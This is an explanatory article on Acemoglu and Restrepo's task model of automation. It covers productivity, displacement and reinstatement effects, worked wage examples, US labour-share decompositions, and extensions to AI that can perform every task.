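# Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model of automation and its extension to AI that can do every task

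## Setting up the model and working out what automation does to wages

The task model of automation is an economic model of what happens to wages, and to the split of income between workers and owners of capital, when machines take over work that people used to do. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, set out its best-known version in *The Race between Man and Machine* (*American Economic Review*, 2018). They treat production as a range of tasks. Making a car, for example, includes designing it, buying parts and welding them together. For each task, a firm chooses between labour and capital, which here includes software as well as machines. Automation is an advance that lets capital do a task that only labour could do before. This definition covers both robots and AI, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) groups industrial robots with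 software and AI that take over accounting or sales work. Any such advance that firms choose to use makes the economy more productive, but the model was built to work out whether it also raises workers' pay.

The idea goes back at least to 1998, when Joseph Zeira described firms that replace workers with machines task by task, and only where wages are high enough to make the swap worthwhile. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers take over routine tasks because programmers can write down the rules for them. Acemoglu and Autor built a general framework in 2011 in which workers of different skills, and machines, each end up with the tasks at which they have a comparative advantage, meaning those they do well relative to the alternatives. The 2018 article added the creation of new tasks for people, whose boost to labour demand is called the reinstatement effect.

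### What is wrong with "better capital"

Most economic models treat technology much more simply. Output depends on capital K and labour L, each multiplied by a productivity term:

Y = F(A_K · K, A_L · L)

Factor-augmenting change raises A_K or A_L, making every machine or every worker more productive, whatever the job. Several economists have modelled robots and AI as a rise in A_K, and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, worked out what this implies for wages. If s_K is capital's share of income and ε is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure of how readily firms swap one for the other when relative prices change, then a 1% rise in A_K raises the wage by s_K/ε percent. Both numbers are positive, so the wage always rises. This happens because, with constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), extra effective capital makes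 each worker more valuable. Modelling automation as a rise in A_K therefore assumes that automation raises wages.

A rise in A_K lowers the labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, only if ε is above 1. Most estimates put ε between 0.5 and 1, which has the further awkward implication that better robots would *raise* the labour share.

Switching to A_L does not help much. A 1% rise in A_L changes the wage by 1 − s_K/ε percent. Even with a capital share of 0.4 and ε at 0.5, the values in the usual range least favourable to wages, the wage still rises by 0.2%. The approach also does poorly at explaining inequality. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated in *Unpacking Skill Bias* (2020) that the productivity of skilled workers would have had to grow by 11.3% a year to produce the rise in the American college premium between 1963 and 1987. They found that this alone implies faster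 overall productivity growth than the country had.

Factor-augmenting change does happen. When a firm replaces an old crane with a faster one, its capital improves and no worker loses a task. *Tasks At Work* (2025), a survey by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Fredric Kong, distinguishes four kinds of technological change: making labour more productive at what it already does, making capital more productive, automating tasks, and creating new ones. The objection is to modelling automation as if it only made capital more productive.

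### Who does which task

Picture the tasks as points on a line from N−1 to N. The economy combines the amounts y(i) of all the tasks into output:

Y = [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1)), with i running from N−1 to N

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Below 1, tasks are complements: plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, and the scarce ones hold output back. (Restrepo's later papers write λ for the same number.)

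A unit of labour produces γ(i) units of task i, and γ(i) rises with i. A unit of capital produces one unit of any task it can do. The results depend only on the ratio of these two productivities, and *Modeling Automation* lets capital's productivity vary across tasks, provided that labour's productivity relative to capital's still rises with i.

Capital can do tasks up to a point I and none beyond it. So above I, y(i) = γ(i)·l(i), where l(i) is the labour that firms put into the task. At or below I,

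y(i) = k(i) + γ(i)·l(i)

where k(i) is capital. The plus sign carries a strong assumption: within an automated task, machine and worker are perfect substitutes. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the field, defends this with the case of a welding robot, which for practical purposes replaces a human at welding car parts, though not at the rest of the job. He also allows that some machines need people to tend them, and that some customers would rather deal with a human.

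Firms assign tasks by comparing costs. One unit of task i costs W/γ(i) with labour, where W is the wage, and R with capital, where R is the rental rate, the cost of using a unit of capital for a period. Firms use capital if both i is no higher than I and R is below W/γ(i). Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and completes ten units in that time, so each unit costs $3. A firm would not use a machine that does the same work for $4 a unit.

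Because labour gets relatively better along the line, there is a cut-off task Ĩ at which the two costs are equal, so γ(Ĩ) = W/R. Capital ends up with every task to the left of I or Ĩ, whichever comes first. If Ĩ comes first, the tasks between Ĩ and I can be automated but aren't, because labour is cheaper, and inventing machines for more tasks (a higher I) changes nothing. An estimate that AI could perform some percentage of tasks is an estimate of I. To work out the effect on wages, one also needs to know what the AI costs to run and what the people cost.

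A general improvement in machines can also push Ĩ to the right. Workers then lose tasks, as they do under automation, but Acemoglu and Restrepo point out in *Modeling Automation* that the wage rises. At Ĩ a firm is indifferent between capital and labour, so switching saves almost nothing, and most of the gain comes from tasks that machines were already doing. Wages can fall only when I comes before Ĩ. Capital would then be cheaper than labour in the next task, and people still do it only because there is no suitable machine. The rest of this section assumes that case.

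In the 2018 model, the line of tasks always has length one, so raising N changes which tasks exist but not how many. When a new task appears at the top, the oldest drops off the bottom. The new task is a new version of existing work in which people have the advantage, and it replaces an old version that machines were doing. Readers often assume that raising N makes the list longer, perhaps partly because the total mass of tasks does grow when new ones appear in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, a later paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, so it matters which version is in use.

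### Productivity against displacement

Hold the amounts of capital and labour fixed for now, and let markets be competitive, so that workers earn the value of what an extra worker adds. The wage then satisfies

ln W = (1/σ) · [ ln Y − ln L + ln Γ ], where Γ = ∫ γ(i)^(σ−1) di over the tasks from I to N

Γ measures how much of the task range people still have, with each task weighted by labour's productivity in it. Automation moves I to the right. Output Y goes up, because firms now do some tasks more cheaply. Γ goes down, because labour has lost those tasks. Differentiating gives

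d ln W / dI = (1/σ) · d ln Y / dI − (1/σ) · γ(I)^(σ−1) / Γ

The part with Y is the productivity effect. Automation makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for the remaining human tasks. The part with Γ is the displacement effect, the labour demand lost when capital takes over tasks. The wage rises if the productivity effect is larger and falls if the displacement effect is larger. In this set-up, automation lowers the labour share whatever the value of σ.

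In the formula, the productivity effect grows with the cost saved by using a machine instead of a worker for the newly automated task. The displacement effect does not depend on that saving, because the worker loses the whole task whether the saving is large or small.

Hence the argument about "so-so" technologies, which are good enough for firms to adopt but not much cheaper than the people they replace. Take a self-checkout till that costs a shop 2% less than a cashier. The cashiers lose the whole task, and the economy gains 2% of its cost, which does next to nothing for the demand for labour elsewhere. A till that cost 95% less would displace the same cashiers while freeing a great deal of spending for other things. For a given set of tasks lost, then, the more impressive machine is the better one for wages. This runs against the usual instinct, which is to fear the most capable technology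 most. (The comparison does hold the set of tasks fixed. A more capable technology may well take more of them.)

In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ = 0.7 and assume that people and machines are equally productive in every task. Displacement then dominates, and wages fall, over a range of capital-output ratios that includes 3, roughly the American figure. The calibration is deliberately simple and holds capital fixed, so it shows that automation can lower wages at ordinary parameter values but gives little evidence of how likely that is.

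### A worked example

In the simplest version of the model, σ = 1 and a unit of labour produces one unit of output in every task, the same as a unit of capital. The share of tasks that capital does is a.

With σ = 1 the formula for output becomes an average of logarithms: ln Y is the integral of ln y(i) over all the tasks. Firms then spend the same amount on each task. Every automated task costs the same per unit, so each gets an equal slice of the capital, K/a. Each human task likewise gets L/(1−a) of the labour. Adding up,

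ln Y = a · ln(K/a) + (1−a) · ln(L/(1−a))

and therefore

Y = (K/a)^a · (L/(1−a))^(1−a)

The derivation is worth doing because Corollary 1 of the 2018 article prints this case without the denominators a and 1−a. They are needed because automation spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates labour in fewer. Without them, when K = L = 1, output equals 1 for any value of a, so automation appears to have no effect on output.

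Workers receive a share 1−a of output, so the wage is W = (1−a)·Y/L, and each unit of capital earns R = a·Y/K. The table shows what happens when a rises from 0.3 to 0.4 with L fixed at 1, first in an economy with little capital (K = 1) and then in one with a lot (K = 8). The last row shows the first economy after its capital has grown.

| | a | K | Output | Wage | Rental rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
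| Little capital, before | 0.3 | 1 | 1.842 | 1.289 | 0.553 | 70% |
| Little capital, after | 0.4 | 1 | 1.960 | 1.176 | 0.784 | 60% |
| Much capital, before | 0.3 | 8 | 3.437 | 2.406 | 0.129 | 70% |
| Much capital, after | 0.4 | 8 | 4.503 | 2.702 | 0.225 | 60% |
| Little capital, long run | 0.4 | 1.79 | 2.475 | 1.485 | 0.553 | 60% |

With K = 1, output rises by 6.4% and the wage falls by 8.8%. With K = 8, output rises by 31% and the wage rises by 12%. The technology is the same in both economies, but the price of capital differs. At the outset, a machine does a task for 43% of what a worker costs when K = 1, and for about 5% when K = 8. This step of automation leaves the wage unchanged when K is about 2.5.

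That 43% means a 57% cost saving, which few managers would call "so-so". In this example, a little more automation changes the log wage at the rate ln(W/R) − 1/(1−a). Starting from a = 0.3, labour has to cost more than about 4.2 times as much as capital for further automation to raise the wage. The threshold for "so-so" automation therefore depends on how much of the task range labour still has. As that range shrinks, the required ratio rises, and at a = 0.4 it has to exceed 5.3.

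The table shows that neither the labour share nor output is enough to tell whether wages rise or fall. In both economies the labour share drops from 70% to 60% and output rises, but workers are better off in only one. A falling labour share means that wages grew more slowly than output per worker, so wages themselves could have risen or fallen.

The example also shows how automation differs from better machines. If a stays at 0.3 and K at 1, doubling the productivity of capital in the tasks it already does raises the wage by 23% and leaves the labour share at 70%. Someone who argues that AI will raise wages because wages rose over two centuries of improving machines may be confusing the two.

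### Letting capital respond

So far the capital stock has been held fixed, and its rental rate has risen 42%, from 0.553 to 0.784. The higher return leads investors to build more machines. Each additional machine earns less, so the rental rate falls until it is back at the level that just makes investment worthwhile. If that level is the old 0.553, capital has to grow from 1 to 1.79. The wage is then 1.485, which is 15% above its starting value, whereas with capital fixed it was 8.8% below.

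The final good is the unit of value, so its price is 1. With σ = 1, the logarithm of that price is a weighted average of the logarithms of the tasks' costs: a·ln R + (1−a)·ln W = 0. Automation shifts some weight from labour, the expensive input, to capital, the cheap one, which would lower the average. If R is back where it was, W must rise to keep the average at zero. Competition among investors has eliminated capital's extra return, so the gain goes to labour.

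The result also holds when σ is not 1. Restrepo gives the general version, which he traces to Herbert Simon in 1965: automation raises the average wage in an efficient, competitive economy with constant returns and a fully elastic supply of capital. "Fully elastic" means that investors will supply any amount of capital at an unchanged rental rate. The table has a single kind of worker, so the fall in wages there comes from automation combined with a capital stock that has not yet adjusted. Anyone who argues that automation has cut everyone's pay therefore needs to explain why capital is scarce or which other condition fails.

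The opposite mistake is to assume that the long-run adjustment happens immediately. In the example, capital has to grow by 26% to bring the wage back to its old level. If automation added three percentage points a year to the growth of capital, that would take about eight years, and the full adjustment about twenty. These figures are illustrative, and the model doesn't predict whether chips and power plants would be built faster than that. A new wave of automation could also begin before capital has adjusted to the last one.

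The labour share also doesn't recover. It stays at 60% in the long run because, with σ = 1, it depends only on a. Extra capital restores some of labour's lost share when σ is below 1 and reduces the share further when σ is above 1. On this view, capital accumulation is partly a response to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Modeling Automation* that accumulation softens the decline of the labour share when σ is below 1, in reply to arguments such as Thomas Piketty's, which blame the decline on accumulation itself.

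The example also has only one kind of worker, so it cannot show who loses when the average wage rises by 15%. In Restrepo's version with many groups, automation can lower the pay of the people it displaces, even with capital in unlimited supply, if they cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are small. Where workers can move freely, all wages rise together.

Evidence from individual companies will not settle any of this, although people often cite it. Firms that adopt robots frequently end up employing more people than their competitors, but this doesn't prove that automation creates jobs. An adopter's costs fall, so it takes sales from rivals, and its workforce can grow while theirs shrinks. Restrepo explains that comparing the two kinds of firm holds wages and total output constant by design, and automation affects wages through those quantities.

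## Adding new tasks and checking the model against US data

If automation were the only kind of technological change, people would do a shrinking share of tasks and earn a shrinking share of income. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that other inventions have prevented this by continuing to create work for people. While machines took over spinning, weaving and later much of farming, employers began to hire machinists, repairmen, conductors, clerks and managers. In the model, these inventions raise N, the top end of the line of tasks.

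### What a new task does to wages

Because each new task replaces an old one that machines were doing, people gain part of the range and capital loses the same amount. In the wage equation, both output Y and labour's part of the range Γ go up:

d ln W / dN = (1/σ) · d ln Y / dN + (1/σ) · γ(N)^(σ−1) / Γ

The part with Y is again a productivity effect, and the part with Γ is the reinstatement effect. Both are positive, so the wage rises, and so does the labour share, whatever the value of σ.

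That result depends on firms adopting the new tasks, which they do only if a person doing the new version costs less per unit than a machine doing the old one, so W/γ(N) has to be below R. In the worked example with little capital (K = 1), automation raised capital's share of tasks from 0.3 to 0.4. If new tasks then replace a tenth of the range, all of it work that machines were doing, capital's share returns to 0.3. Once that switch is complete, a worker costs 2.33 times as much as a machine, so firms will make the whole switch only if people are more than 2.33 times as productive in the new tasks as in the old ones. If people are three times as productive, output rises from 1.960 to 2.056 and the labour share returns to 70%. The wage rises to 1.439, which is 22% higher than after the automation and 12% higher than before it.

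The rental rate drops from 0.784 to 0.617, so some of the workers' gain comes from the owners of capital. This transfer matters most for new tasks that are barely worth adopting. They add almost nothing to output but still raise the wage, because the reinstatement effect doesn't depend on how much money the new task saves. They therefore help workers, unlike "so-so" automation.

### Why the two kinds of invention might keep pace

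On a balanced growth path, output grows at a constant rate and the shares of labour and capital stay constant. People do a part N − I of the task range. If automation (I) advances by 0.02 a year and new tasks (N) by 0.01, that part shrinks by 0.01 a year, and if it starts at 0.7 it vanishes in seventy years. If new tasks advance faster than automation, the part done by machines shrinks to nothing instead. So the labour share can stay constant only if I and N advance at the same speed. Output then grows because people are more productive in each new version of a task than in the last.

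It would be a remarkable coincidence if two unrelated streams of invention kept to the same speed. The 2018 article offers a reason why they might. The economy has a fixed number of scientists, of whom S_I work on automation and S_N on new tasks:

dI/dt = κ_I · S_I and dN/dt = κ_N · S_N

The two κ terms measure how much of the task range one scientist can automate or create in a year. Inventors earn more when their invention saves firms more, and scientists choose the more profitable kind of invention to work on. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages new tasks.

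The worked example shows how this happens while capital is fixed. Before the automation, giving one more task to a machine cut the cost of that task by 57%. Afterwards it cuts the cost by only 33%, because the wage has fallen and the rental rate has risen. Firms will also now adopt the first new task if people are 1.5 times as productive in it, whereas before people had to be 2.33 times as productive.

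Once capital has had time to grow, though, the example gives the opposite answer, with a worker costing 2.7 times as much as a machine, more than at the outset. But the example assumes that people are equally good at every existing task. In the full model, γ(i) rises along the line, so each further step of automation has to reach work at which people are better. Labour's cost per unit in the next task then falls even though the wage has gone up. The long-run correction therefore depends on comparative advantage, and an argument that relies only on "automation makes workers cheap" is incomplete.

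In a research brief on the article, Acemoglu and Restrepo call this force powerful but say there is "no guarantee" that it is powerful enough. It also fails altogether if capital is cheap enough relative to labour, and the economy then automates every task.

After a one-off burst of automation, the economy returns to its old balanced growth path and labour share, provided the model's self-correction works. But if automating becomes permanently easier, Corollary 2 of the 2018 article shows that the economy ends up growing faster with a permanently lower labour share. Suppose one scientist could automate as many tasks as another could create, and κ_I then doubles. For I and N to move at the same speed again, a third of the scientists must work on automation and two thirds on new tasks, and both then advance a third faster than before. At the old labour share, though, automation now pays far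 too well for scientists to choose that split. Automation runs ahead until the remaining tasks are so much less profitable to automate that both kinds of research pay equally. Anyone who cites the model to argue that labour's share will recover from AI therefore has to claim that AI is a one-off burst of automation, not a lasting improvement in the ability to automate.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

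Nobody records when tasks move between labour and capital, so in their 2019 article Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these changes from industry data on pay, output and the prices of labour and capital. Total pay equals output times the labour share, which let them split the growth of total pay into several parts. One part comes from higher productivity and another from the shift of activity between industries with high and low labour shares. The rest comes from changes in the labour share within each industry, which they had to separate into the effect of prices and the effect of tasks.

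When σ is below 1, an industry's labour share rises if labour becomes more expensive relative to capital, even if no task changes hands. They took σ to be 0.8 and subtracted this effect:

change in task content = Δ ln s_L − (1−σ) · (1−s_L) · (Δ ln W − Δ ln R − g)

Here s_L is the industry's labour share and g is an assumed growth rate for labour's productivity relative to capital's. Take an industry with a labour share of 60%, in which wages rise by 10% relative to the rental rate after allowing for g. Prices alone would lift the share to about 60.5%. If it falls to 58% instead, the method attributes the whole gap of 2.5 percentage points to a change in how tasks are divided between labour and capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo then averaged the results over five years, counted an industry's negative values as displacement and its positive values as reinstatement, and summed across industries,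 weighting each by its share of total pay.

From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, close to the equality that balanced growth requires. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35%. That gap of 0.35 percentage points a year adds up to about 10% less labour demand over three decades. Slower productivity growth also held back pay in this period, so the change in tasks explains only part of the slowdown in pay growth.

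Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Unpacking Skill Bias* contains a different set of estimates, which people often quote as totals. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* gives displacement of 17% and reinstatement of 19% for 1947–1987, then 16% and 10% for 1987–2016. It looks as if displacement stood still and reinstatement halved, but the earlier period is eleven years longer. Dividing by the number of years gives a fairer comparison:

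| Estimate | Period | Displacement (% a year) | Reinstatement (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 article | 1947–1987 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 2019 article | 1987–2017 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| *Unpacking Skill Bias* | 1947–1987 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| *Unpacking Skill Bias* | 1987–2016 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

In both sets, reinstatement slowed by about a quarter. Displacement sped up by nearly half in the 2019 article and by about 30% in the other.

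All these numbers are residuals, meaning what is left after the calculation accounts for other factors, so their accuracy depends on its assumptions. The method assumes that markets are competitive. If a few firms gain the power to charge more and keep the difference as profit, the labour share falls even without new machines, and the method counts that fall as displacement. The method also assumes that no industry both loses and gains tasks within the same five years. If automation reduces an industry's labour demand by 1% a year while new tasks add 0.8%, the method records 0.2% displacement and no reinstatement. Both published rates are therefore probably too low, though the difference between them is unaffected. In support of their interpretation, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that task content had moved against labour in industries with more automation technology, and towards labour in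 industries that scored higher on proxies for new tasks.

If the self-correcting mechanism were strong, the increase in automation after 1987 should have drawn scientists towards new tasks, but reinstatement was slower over the next thirty years than before. A permanent change that made automation easier could explain this, since scientists would then move towards automation for a while and new tasks would slow down. But the decomposition has no data on scientists or on what their inventions earned, so it can't distinguish that explanation from a weak correction.

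The labour share, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines as the percentage of output that accrues to workers, has continued to fall. The bureau's preliminary figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1%, which Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports as the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose by 2.9% and real hourly pay by 1.4%. These figures don't show what caused the fall, and a lower labour share is not in itself evidence that AI has had an effect.

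### New job titles

A more direct way to find new tasks is to look for new job titles. The economist Jeffrey Lin did this by comparing successive editions of official occupation lists. In their 2018 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo used his data to link about 60% of US job growth between 1980 and 2015 to occupations with new titles. In their 2019 article, they linked "about half" to such occupations. Both figures are rough because they measure growth in occupations where new titles appeared, and many people in those occupations had jobs with old titles.

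Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) extended Lin's approach back to 1940 in *New Frontiers*. They used an index of about 30,000 occupational titles that Census Bureau staff use to classify people's descriptions of their own work and update every decade. Staff added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Autor, Chin and colleagues estimate that most Americans now work in specialties that have appeared since 1940. Up to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A steady flow of new tasks can therefore still leave out the people automation displaced.

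The same team also tested where new work comes from. They compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. If a patent resembled what the occupation produces, they counted it as augmentation. For instance, a method for strengthening fingernails creates work for nail technicians. If it resembled the tasks that workers carry out, as an automatic mail-processing machine does for mail handlers, they counted it as automation. A patent could be both or neither. Occupations exposed to one kind are usually exposed to the other, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Still, new job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, but not where there was more automation. To get closer to cause and effect, the team used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later ones. In this analysis, augmentation created new work and raised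 employment in an occupation, while automation reduced employment and created no new work.

This is good evidence for treating automation and new tasks as separate forces, as the model does. However, the evidence fits the model's definitions less closely than it seems to. For example, the procedure links a patent for a wash-and-wear coat to the automation of laundry work. The coat reduces the demand for laundry workers, but no machine takes over their task.

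The findings don't settle whether automation indirectly encourages new tasks, either. Autor and colleagues compare occupations with one another, but in the model automation encourages new tasks through wages across the whole economy. For example, if a machine replaced some mail sorters, the cheaper labour could make new tasks profitable in health care, and comparing mail sorters with nurses would miss that effect.

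They also found that demand for an occupation's output affects how quickly it gains new titles. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the growth of new titles in the occupations it hit, and demographic changes that raised demand sped it up. This helps explain the new jobs in personal services, where there was little augmenting technology. Nail care, for example, became a specialty partly because more people were paying for it. In the task model, by contrast, only scientists create new tasks.

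Evidence of this kind arrives late, because a title enters the index only after enough people hold the job. There is very little yet for generative AI. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found that few studies look at job creation. They knew of none that tries to predict new occupations systematically. They do report new AI-specific roles in China and on online freelancing sites, and falls of 20–50% in demand on those sites for skills such as writing and translation.

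### Whether the new tasks have to go to people

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks by letting γ(i) rise with i. Nothing else in the model explains this advantage. The economist Daniel Susskind criticized a closely related assumption in *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017). Earlier task models gave optimistic results because machines raise the value of the tasks they can't do. Susskind accepts that machines have this effect, but sees no reason why people should be the ones to perform those tasks.

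In Susskind's model, producing each good requires two tasks, one that only "traditional" capital can do and one that either a worker or "advanced" capital can do. More traditional capital makes the second task more valuable. As advanced capital improves and accumulates, it takes over the second task for one good after another. The wage falls towards zero and capital's share of income rises to 100%. Susskind points out that economists have repeatedly misjudged which tasks machines can do. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving as an example of a task that resisted automation, and an early driverless car appeared two years later.

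The model has a fixed range of goods and no new tasks, so it doesn't show what would happen if new tasks kept arriving. The collapse of wages also depends on a fixed stock of traditional capital, whose owners collect a growing return. If investors could supply every kind of capital at an unchanged rental rate, Simon and Restrepo's result would apply and the average wage would rise. Susskind's question about who does the work still applies to new tasks, because people won't necessarily do them better than machines.

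The assumption that new tasks go to people is reasonably defensible for the past. New work usually needs expertise gained through study, an apprenticeship or practice, according to Autor and colleagues, and people did acquire it. Job titles alone can't establish this, because a census of people lists only people's jobs, and the team say they have no way to measure new tasks that went straight to machines. The labour share is more useful, because it would have fallen if machines had taken most of the new tasks. Between 1947 and 1987 reinstatement almost exactly offset displacement, so people must have received a large part of them. This argument is weaker for the years since 1987, and it gives no reason to expect new tasks to keep going to people if machines can learn new work as quickly as people.

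### Whether more tasks mean more output

Adding tasks also poses a mathematical problem. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out that when tasks are complements, adding one can easily reduce output, because production then needs every task and the same workers are spread across more of them.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Let people do all the tasks, equally well, and let M be the number of tasks (strictly, their total mass). Each task gets L/M of the labour, and the production function becomes

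Y = L · M^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, so 10% more tasks means 17% less output. No firm would adopt such an invention.

The 2018 model avoids this because new tasks replace old ones and M never changes. In a 2018 draft of their later article, Acemoglu and Restrepo also give a version in which the range of tasks grows. They multiply output by the number of tasks raised to the power 1/(1−σ), which exactly cancels the loss in the equation above, and report that the general results are similar. This makes the mathematics consistent, but it assumes that each added task brings just enough extra productivity to offset the loss from adding it.

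Jones and Tonetti prefer to keep the list of tasks fixed and add new procedures for doing them. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. A new procedure has the same effect as making labour or capital more productive at an existing task. Since they also assume that a task never returns from machines to people, their version has no reinstatement effect. They tried a richer model in which new goods bring new tasks, found that it gave many of the same predictions, and left it for future research.

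The job titles only partly fit the replacement story. Autor and colleagues found that new work is often new expertise within an existing activity, or a niche that has grown large enough to support specialists, and only rarely a wholly new pursuit. A solar electrician is a plausible new version of an electrician. But in the 2018 model, new tasks replace old versions that machines were doing, and neither solar electricians nor nail technicians took their work back from a machine. The version of the model in which the range of tasks grows describes jobs like these better, and that version needs the multiplier.

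## Wages when AI can do every task

In the examples so far, people always keep some of the tasks. In the full 2018 version of the model, where the capital stock can grow, this is only one possible outcome. Another is that machines do every task and the labour share is zero.

### The condition for full automation

Proposition 4 of the 2018 article works out when each outcome occurs if technology advances at a given pace. Suppose machines can do every task, so that I has caught up with N. Firms still compare costs, and the long-run cost of capital depends on savers, who keep adding machines until a unit of capital rents for ρ + δ + θg. Here ρ is the discount rate, which measures savers' impatience, δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, g is the growth rate, and θ measures how much savers want to smooth their spending over time. Let B be the output of one unit of capital when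 machines do everything. If B is higher than the rent, a firm with no workers at all makes a profit, and such firms expand until machines do all the work. Rearranging gives the condition

ρ < B − δ − θg

With δ = 0.1, θ = 2 and g = 0.02, the right-hand side is 1% if B is 0.15 and 36% if B is 0.5. At a discount rate of 4%, people therefore keep some tasks if B is 0.15 but none if B is 0.5.

When the condition fails, people keep some tasks even though machines could do them all. A unit of capital produces the same amount in every task, while a person produces more in each newer one. Wages rise over time, but human productivity in the newest tasks rises just as fast, so labour stays cheaper there. In Proposition 6, scientists choose between working on automation and creating new tasks. This adds the self-correcting balance described earlier, but the same condition still determines whether people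 keep any tasks.

General AI threatens this assumption about new tasks more than any other in the model. If AI gets better from one new task to the next as quickly as people do, people have no advantage in the newest work. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, and that the proof-checking program Lean confirmed the proof the next day. Moon's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) reports that the models also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Results like these make it hard to argue that machines are good only at old, standardized work.

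The proofs are evidence about what AI can do, but they don't show that people have lost their comparative advantage. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how firms combine people and AI, points out that in the task model people can stay employed even if AI is more productive at every task, because only relative prices matter. If AI is ten times as productive as a person in old tasks and twice as productive in new ones, people still have the comparative advantage in the new ones. Applying the model therefore also requires knowing whether AI's lead is smaller in new work than in old.

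*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives some reason to expect any such gap to close. It models an economy in which doing a task produces data, and the data make machines better at that task. When tasks are complements, machines end up doing nearly all of them, and wages rise for a while and then level off. In the long run machines take over slowly, because the last tasks are cheaper to leave to people. The model has a fixed range of tasks, but its logic seems to apply to new ones too. People would have the advantage in a new task only until their own work had produced enough data.

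### A fixed list of tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024) leave new tasks out of their model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the entries in a job description. On this view, inventions only recombine tasks from a fixed list. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of things people already did: deciding what they want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. The new job titles discussed earlier can't refute this view, since a new title may just describe a new combination of old tasks.

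Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the computing resources a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold of complexity that rises over time. If complexity has a maximum, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests, machines become able to do every task at some definite date. Otherwise, there are always some tasks they can't do.

The earlier formula, Y = (K/a)^a · (L/(1−a))^(1−a), shows what happens to wages on the way. Take an economy with one unit of labour and 1,000 units of capital, each of which can do as much as a unit of labour:

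| Share of tasks done by capital (a) | Output | Wage | Rental rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 | 0.03 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 414 | 83 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 694 | 69 | 0.62 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 987 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 1% |
| 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

The wage peaks at about 83, when machines do roughly 82% of tasks. Beyond that point, automation crowds people into so few tasks that the displacement effect dominates and the wage falls. Raising the automated share of tasks from 80% to 90% increases output by two thirds but lowers the wage by 16%. At full automation, a person and a unit of capital are interchangeable, so output is K + L and each earns 1.

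The wage falls to 1 slightly earlier, at a = 0.999. By then each human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital, and people start working alongside machines in automated tasks. Korinek and Suh show that this point depends only on the ratio of capital to labour, not on σ. The remaining human tasks therefore don't protect wages once there are too few of them, even though they are essential.

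A rise in wages during the early stages of automation is therefore weak evidence about what wages will do later. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that the labour share at which wages peak depends only on the capital-to-labour ratio. In the example, it is about 18% with 1,000 units of capital and 78% with one. They estimate that the labour share is still above the wage-maximizing level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so more automation would raise wages there. This estimate applies to a small increase in automation from current levels, and AI that took over most of the remaining tasks at once could move an economy past the point where wages peak.

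### Can capital catch up?

The table holds capital fixed. If capital adjusts in the long run, as described earlier, the wage is far higher when automation is nearly complete. With a = 0.9 and the rental rate at its earlier long-run level of 0.553, the wage would be about 208, but capital would have to grow to about 3,400 times labour.

At full automation, investors can no longer bring the rental rate back to its old level by building more machines, so Simon and Restrepo's result about long-run wages doesn't apply. When a = 1, the price equation from the first section, a·ln R + (1−a)·ln W = 0, reduces to ln R = 0. The rental rate then stays at 1 however many machines investors build, because no task still needs scarce human labor, which would lower the return on each additional machine. Machines can replace people in every task, so the wage can't exceed the rental rate and stays at 1 too.

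Before that point, the outcome depends on whether capital accumulates faster than automation advances. Korinek and Suh work this out for a list of tasks with no top, where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. In their calibration σ is 0.5, and an economy run almost entirely by machines grows by 18% a year. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks a year, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there, even though human tasks never run out. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep rising, but faster automation slows them down. Below 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster: at 1% a year, they grow by 2%. (For the middle range, the proposition as printed has the labour share going to one. It must go to zero, because at 12%, for example, output grows by 18% a year and wages by only 12%.)

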